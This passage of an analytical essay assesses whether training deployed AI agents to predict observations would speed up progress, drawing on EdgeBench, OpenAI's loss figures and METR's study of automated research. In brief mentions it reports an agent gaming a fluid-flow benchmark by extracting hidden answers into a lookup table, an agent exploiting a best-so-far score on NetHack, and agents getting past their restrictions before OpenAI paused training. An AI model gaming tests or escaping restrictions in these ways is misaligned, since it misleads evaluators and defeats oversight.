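where $t$ is time spent on the task, $S_{\max}$ is the highest score the curve approaches, $t_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the time needed to reach half of it, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the score rises. The mean $R^2$ was 0.998. The same curve fitted runs of up to 72 hours on a smaller set of tasks. When the team fitted it to the first 6.5 hours only, its forecasts for the rest of the 12 hours had a typical error of less than one point.

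That forecast is less impressive than it sounds because most of the improvement came early. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve, so only about three points of improvement were left to forecast. A rough fit to these published scores puts the curve's midpoint at about 50 minutes, which means the forecasts tested only the flattening part of the curve.

The team explains its S-shaped curve by proposing that each solved part of a task helps with the unsolved parts. If $x$ is the share solved, progress is proportional to $x(1-x)$, so it is slow at first, fastest in the middle, and slow again when little remains. The team measures time on a logarithmic scale because it assumes that harder parts take exponentially more searching. These assumptions lead to the formula, but three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to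 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the chosen curve. The team acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between the curves and prefers its own because of the proposed mechanism.

The team also compared newer and older models on 18 tasks where their first attempts scored about the same. It defined learning speed as the average gain over two hours. Among the leading models, learning speed doubled about every three months. It rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

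EdgeBench doesn't measure online observation prediction because the models' weights never change. Agents improve by keeping feedback in their context and files, and what they learn on one task doesn't carry over to the next. They do learn within a task. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts. But a developer can't use the curve to predict what happens after training on another trillion interaction tokens.

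The score also records only the best result so far, so it can't fall. During development of a task based on the game NetHack, an agent found that making its play more random raised the chance of an unusually high score. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. The team revised or excluded tasks where it found such problems, but a best-so-far score would still hide any loss of skill, one of the main risks of repeated weight updates.

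Time on the task is a poor substitute for data or compute. A faster model gets more feedback in an hour, and service interruptions reduce what an agent can do. GPT-5.4 had more interruptions in the second half of its runs, and its scores departed from the forecast in that half. Including these delays is reasonable when comparing products, but makes it harder to tell how much an agent learns from each observation.

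Averaging also hides how learning happens. On individual tasks, scores often stayed flat for hours and then jumped. In one reconstruction of a gravitational-wave signal, only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 percentage points. The average curve became smoother as the team included more tasks. Static pretraining may work similarly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, 2026) analysed more than 100 training runs and found that models learned individual tokens in short bursts. These bursts were spread over training and added up to a smooth overall curve. Developers therefore can't use a reliable average curve to predict when an agent will learn a particular skill.

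### An experiment to settle the question

A direct test would start with models of five sizes, say from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, all pretrained in the same way. For each size, researchers would train four versions with the same additional compute. Each would spend half of it on the same RL tasks and use the other half differently:

| Version | Use of the other half |
|---|---|
| More static data | Predicting new web text and code |
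| Recorded interaction | Predicting observations in other models' logs |
| On-policy prediction | Producing new rollouts and predicting their observations |
| RL alone | Producing new rollouts and learning from their rewards |

Every version needs some RL because predicting observations doesn't give a model a goal. More static data can make later RL work better. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for the same RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss earned higher rewards, and models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster during RL. It searched 400 ways to divide each compute budget between pretraining and RL. Researchers should likewise try several divisions here, because an equal split could favour one version by accident.

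At equal compute, on-policy prediction trains on fewer tokens than static training, because producing or reading each token in a rollout takes about $2N$ FLOPs on top of the usual $6N$ for training on it. If observations make up half the tokens in a rollout, each one takes about $16N$ FLOPs, compared with $6N$ for a static token, so on-policy prediction would need an exchange rate above about 2.7 to be worth the compute. If a company's product has already generated the rollouts, the rate only needs to exceed 2. If the developer is already running RL on them, as in ECHO, the extra loss adds very little compute. Researchers should therefore report results both with and without the compute used to produce the rollouts, including those in the recorded logs.

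The tests should use environments that none of the models has seen, with an equal number of rollouts from each model and some from an unrelated agent. Every model would predict the observations in all of these rollouts. Researchers would also track each model's loss on its own rollouts, which shows how well it predicts what it will face.

Researchers could estimate $k$ by training the static-data version on several amounts of text and finding how many extra tokens it needs to match the loss of each interaction version. Repeating this for different model sizes and ages of data would show whether a single value of $k$ is good enough.

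Experiments should measure task success in the same environments, averaging over all attempts instead of keeping the best. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 53% four times out of five takes about 4,400 independent attempts per model version. Testing every version on the same tasks would reduce that number, and training each version more than once would show how much results vary by chance.

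Repeated feedback can also spoil a test. In an early version of an EdgeBench task on fluid flow, an agent used over 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers, then got a perfect score from a lookup table, while the best attempt that used physics scored 0.165 out of 1. Limiting feedback in the final tests would prevent this, and replacing the tests regularly would keep them relevant. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with dated problems, Thomas and colleagues found that year-old results were less than half as accurate as month-old results at predicting the next month's score.

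### Results that would support or refute a law

Before training the largest models, researchers should fit the law to the four smaller sizes and publish its predictions. They should also predict each month's performance in advance from earlier months' results. The law should beat a forecast that simply repeats the latest result. This baseline is stronger than it may seem, since in Thomas and colleagues' tests it had about a third less error than a forecast that averaged all past years' results. The law should also beat a version with $k$ fixed at 1, since otherwise there is no reason to distinguish interaction data from static data.

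| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| On-policy prediction has the lowest loss and highest task success, and the law predicts the largest models' results | Strong support for a useful law of online prediction |
| Recorded interaction does as well as on-policy prediction | Interaction data help, but the model doesn't need to produce them itself |
| More static data do as well as either kind of interaction data | Interaction data aren't worth their extra cost |
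| On-policy prediction lowers the loss, but RL alone gives equal or better task success | The law describes forecasting, not capability |
| The advantage of on-policy prediction shrinks steadily as models grow | The method may not help the largest models |
| The fit is good, but researchers have to change the constants every month | The formula describes past results but can't guide investment |

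On-policy prediction might help with terminals, where the model's own mistakes produce unusual errors, but add little for web searches. A separate law for each environment would then be more useful than one average. In a test with real users, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the four versions and would need many more attempts to measure small differences.

The law could still hold if $k$ varied. If $k$ fell predictably with model size or the age of the data, researchers could add that relationship to the formula and test the new version on another set of models. But if $k$ changed unpredictably between similar environments or repeated runs, there would be no stable exchange rate, and a developer could no longer use one experiment to decide how much interaction data to collect for the next.

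## Whether online prediction would speed up progress

Online prediction might do little to speed up AI progress, even if each interaction token improved a model as much as ten static ones, because developers may have other ways to reach the same ability with fewer resources. Its effect depends on how it compares with what they would otherwise do with the same people and chips: larger pretraining runs, RL on more tasks, longer contexts, and a growing amount of AI help with the research itself.

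### The case for learning from deployment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that AI will soon outgrow human data. They think the human data that could still improve a strong agent in mathematics, coding and science has run out or soon will. An agent keeps producing new data by acting, and the data improves as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million by interacting with a proof checker.

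Silver and Sutton's design includes a world model in the narrow sense used here. A health assistant would predict how a user's sleep and heart rate would change after it recommended a gym, and what the user would say next. It would plan with these predictions and correct the model when they were wrong. This is close to Lang's proposal with a reward added. AlphaProof is weak evidence for using a world model, though. It learned by RL from an exact checker, its mistakes didn't affect any users, and Silver and Sutton don't claim that predicting the checker's output helped.

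Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), is more interested in skills without such a checker. He calls a task "grindable" if developers can run many attempts in parallel on identical copies of the environment. Repairing software is grindable. Buying something on Amazon is less grindable, even though success is easy to verify, because Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel thinks this partly explains why agents have been slower to master computer use than coding. Building a company or winning an election is far less grindable still, because one attempt takes months or years and nobody can rerun it with a single decision changed.

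He argues that the most valuable information for skills like these appears only in deployment, where a model's mistakes in real organisations become visible. He estimates that inference, the computation used to answer users, makes up 30% to 50% of a laboratory's total computation, and complains that it does almost nothing to improve the model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites an estimate of 44% for OpenAI.

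The laboratory would need extra compute to learn from all that experience. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading or writing it. If inference uses 40% of a laboratory's compute, training on every token of traffic could take up to 120%. The real figure would be lower, because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently. Training on one session in a hundred would take about 1%, which is manageable if the laboratory can tell which sessions are worth learning from.

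Patel's hardest cases are also hard to solve with his own remedy. He estimates that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training. An agent that advised on US Senate races would see only about 35 results every two years, far too few to learn from alone. Predicting observations would help a little, because each poll and voter's reply would also be a training target, but the agent would still need a way to connect those predictions to winning.

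### The case for keeping the weights fixed

Patel describes the laboratories as betting that RL on millions of verifiable tasks will teach general skills, such as recovering from errors over weeks of ambiguous work. An agent with those skills could learn what a new workplace requires within a session. A reader of Patel's December 2025 essay proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster, with no further training. *EdgeBench* comes close to this test. It found that among leading models with frozen weights, the speed of improvement within a task doubled about every three months. The comparison doesn't isolate the number of training environments, but it shows that learning on the job can improve quickly without weight updates.

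Patel doubts that RL generalises this well. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it.

Longer contexts could replace weight updates more directly. New employees often need six months to become useful, and a model might keep its first six months of work in its context. The 25-hour Codex run used 13 million tokens. At that rate, six months of work, or about 1,000 hours, would take 520 million. The largest context windows that Transformer mentions hold about 2 million. Much of the 520 million would be repetition, so good notes could shrink it a great deal. Patel's stronger objection is that no context could hold the lessons from every user.

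Simulators could give agents the practice they lack. Developers already build copies of applications such as Gmail and Slack for agents to use. Building these by hand is slow, but Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once coding agents can build accurate copies themselves. Learned simulators such as the Qwen team's need only recorded interactions. The Qwen team's gains in real environments suggest that Sutton and Javed are too sweeping when they call synthetic data "a big mistake" in their Sequoia Capital interview. However, a simulator can't supply unrecorded facts about a particular company.

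Much deployment traffic is also routine. In his December essay, Patel himself expected the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less. One reader replied that in a job like research, even the billionth copy might come across something important. They disagree about how much rare situations matter. If a situation comes up once in a million sessions, a thousand agents with a thousand sessions each will see it about once. A million such agents will see it about a thousand times, but they will add almost nothing to what the first thousand learned about common requests.

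Most of the published gains, including ECHO's, come from small models with low scores. ECHO's benefit on TerminalBench-2.0 nearly vanished when the model had first learned from expert demonstrations, and frontier models have had far more training of that kind. GPT-5.4 also came close to the Qwen team's largest specialised model at predicting environments. A frontier model may therefore already know much of what observation prediction would teach it. Repeated updates could also make a model forget what it has learned. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found much worse forgetting under one kind of self-distillation than under GRPO.

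### The record since 2024

The slowdown that prompted Lang's note looks less clear in retrospect. In 2024 Anthropic promised a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus, then removed the release date from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024) cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the model had trained well and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data and rewards for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If SemiAnalysis was right, part of the apparent slowdown came from a decision about which model to sell rather than from disappointing training runs.

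OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's article attributes the pause in pretraining growth to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The research organisation Epoch AI adds that OpenAI faced heavy competitive pressure and that scaling up post-training on a large new model takes a lot of time and testing.

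Models still kept improving on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. Since 2024 the rate has been between 14 and 16 points a year, depending on the dates chosen.

No frontier laboratory has disclosed training deployed models online to predict observations. Either none did, and progress reached this rate without the method, or some did so secretly, and it caused no obvious change in the index's trend. In either case, we don't know how fast progress would have been if every laboratory had used it.

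### OpenAI's pretraining losses

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, of the company's base models in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test set is a fixed, held-out snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column below converts the losses into probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

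| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model used on open problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities he can't specify |

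The improvement was very uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5, and then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect that kind of progress, because reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering that loss.

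In April 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from supervised learning on human data was "demonstrably slowing". OpenAI's figures fit that claim for 2025 but not for 2026. OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. Pretraining on a fixed corpus could evidently still produce substantial progress, so Lang's diagnosis that companies were scaling the wrong thing was at best incomplete.

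One reason for caution is that Pachocki doesn't say what the corpus contains. It may include records of agents' sessions, in which case ordinary next-token training would already cover some observations. Measurement may also explain part of the long flat stretch. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if the new one packs more text into each token, the loss per token rises and hides real progress. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

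OpenAI could produce the most informative curve for online world modelling by measuring the same base models' loss on the output that tools returned to its agents, but it hasn't published this curve. If the loss on tool output fell along with the loss on code, static pretraining would already be teaching models to predict the results of actions. If the loss on tool output stayed flat while the loss on code fell, Lang's case would be much stronger.

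### Automated research as another explanation

AI systems now help to build their successors, which could speed up progress even if the prediction target stays the same. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

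METR estimated that AI contributed about 80% of the acceleration but called the figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the estimate is right, about 0.72 of the extra 0.9 came from AI assistance and 0.18 from everything else. The gain from any training method that Anthropic's staff devised without much AI help, including online prediction, would be part of that 0.18.

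The steady public index is consistent with this finding. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration shows up clearly only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagreed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that AI was speeding up the company's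 research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Automated research makes it harder to judge whether online prediction speeds up progress. If a laboratory adopted online prediction in 2027 and progress then doubled, automated research could explain the whole change. To separate the two effects, the laboratory would have to compare versions with and without online prediction, built by the same researchers with the same tools.

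Automation could make online prediction either less or more important. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would strengthen the main rival to online prediction. But OpenAI expects the parts of research that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. Waiting for people to react to a product is one of them, so a method that learns more from each reaction might become more valuable as the rest of research speeds up.

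### Predictions about continual learning

Several prominent people have made public claims about when models will learn continually. Most of the claims in the table come from Transformer's January 2026 article, and Patel's second claim comes from his December essay.

| Person and date | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | A major bottleneck that won't be solved within a few years | Holding, with time still to run |
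| Dario Amodei, August 2025 | Some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems" | No deadline, and no public result that settles it |
| Ilya Sutskever, late 2025 | Agreed with Patel that it is a major bottleneck | A diagnosis with no date |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, late 2025 | "Solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | No public sign of it |
| Dwarkesh Patel, December 2025 | A first version under that name in 2026, human level in another 5 to 10 years | Partial matches for the first half, too early for the second |

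Douglas's prediction is the easiest to score, although people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying", and a lab could have solved the problem without saying so. No frontier lab appears to have announced a general model whose weights change through live use. Cursor's Composer learns from its users every few hours, but it does so through RL and only for programming.

A method from Thinking Machines, another AI company, is a second partial match. As Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it, the method trains a model on new material, then uses the earlier version as a teacher to restore behaviour that the training erased. Thinking Machines presents this as a route to continual learning.

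The sceptics in Transformer's article didn't think AI progress depended on continual learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe". He meant that it is a fascinating puzzle developers can skip, because ordinary scaling will produce the same result. Mowshowitz thought AI would transform the world without it. The past year fits their view better than Douglas's, since models improved a great deal while the disclosed methods for frontier releases still kept weights fixed after deployment. But this doesn't show that scaling has replaced learning on the job, and in June Patel still considered such learning the next big breakthrough.

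### A jump, a steeper trend or a loop

The claim that online prediction would accelerate progress could mean three things. Suppose Epoch's index would rise by 15 points a year without online prediction. A one-time gain might add 5 points and leave the later pace unchanged. A steeper trend might raise the pace to 20 points every year. In a self-reinforcing loop, each improvement helps produce a larger one, so the index might rise by 20 points in the first year, and each later year's rise might be 25% larger than the one before. The table shows how far each would put the index ahead of the original trend.

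| Kind of speed-up | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Steeper trend | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Self-reinforcing loop | 5 points | 15 points | 55 points |

All three look the same after a year, so an early success could easily lead people to expect too much. A single matched comparison, with and without the prediction loss, is enough to establish a one-time gain, and ECHO provides one for small models. Establishing a steeper trend requires such comparisons at several model sizes and over several rounds of data, with an advantage that keeps growing. An exchange rate that rose as interaction data accumulated would be good evidence of a steeper trend.

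RL is an example of how a temporary gain can look like a steeper trend. METR used to estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled every 7 months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, METR's revised estimates imply growth of about tenfold a year. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL uses a sizeable share of compute.

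A laboratory can multiply a small budget quickly only while it remains small. The same limit would apply to interaction data. A company that increased this data tenfold a year, starting from 0.1% of its training mix, would reach 10% in two years, but could not sustain that rate for another year unless its total training budget also grew.

Establishing that there is a loop requires evidence that a better model produces more useful data. Researchers could have a weak and a strong version of an agent each collect the same number of sessions, train identical copies of a third model on the two sets, and compare the results. If the copy trained on the strong agent's sessions improved more, and the difference grew over successive rounds, there would be a loop. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can repeat its updates, but not that each update makes the next more valuable. The diminishing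 returns Patel expects would weaken such a loop. Automated research might sustain one without any learning from users.

### Who would benefit and what the pauses mean

Companies with many users would gain the most, if they are allowed to train on their traffic. That favours OpenAI and Google in consumer products, and SpaceX, which owns Cursor, in programming. Labs that sell mainly to businesses would gain less. Developers without a popular product would have to rely on simulators and public logs.

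Patel doubts that the first company to make continual learning work would get far ahead of its rivals. He expects them to work out the method by using the product, and notes that earlier supposed advantages, such as engagement with chatbots, did little to reduce competition. He is probably right about the method, but the leader's records of what its users do are harder to copy, so it could keep an advantage in whatever those users do most.

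Users would get a model that had learned from other people's problems, but the model might also teach their competitors what it learned from them. A law firm's agent has access to how the firm prepares a case, and an update to shared weights could pass some of that know-how to every other firm using the model. Giving each firm a separate adapter would prevent this, but would also lose the pooled learning that makes deployment data attractive.

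Training pauses like those of 2026 could also interrupt online learning. After incidents in which its agents got past their restrictions, OpenAI paused deployment-focused RL on its latest models for two weeks in the summer. In September it said it would pause most other work on its most capable models, including training and any inference that used tools. A lab that trains and deploys separately can stop training and keep selling its current model. A lab that updates live could stop updating and sell the last version it had reviewed, as long as customers didn't depend on constant updates. A halt to tool use would also cut off the new data.

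Live updating also means training the model during customers' sessions, so a laboratory would have to extend the isolation and monitoring it applies to its own experiments to agents working in real email accounts and company systems. *Teaching AI to learn* raises the related risk that malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if every piece of feedback changed its weights.

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour better. A developer could check each live update against such a limit in minutes by scoring the new weights on a fixed test set. But a model that got better at predicting terminal output and what people do might become a much more capable agent while its loss on OpenAI's code hardly changed. To set limits for a model that learns in use, developers would therefore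 need specific tests of how well it predicts observations and what it can do with those predictions.
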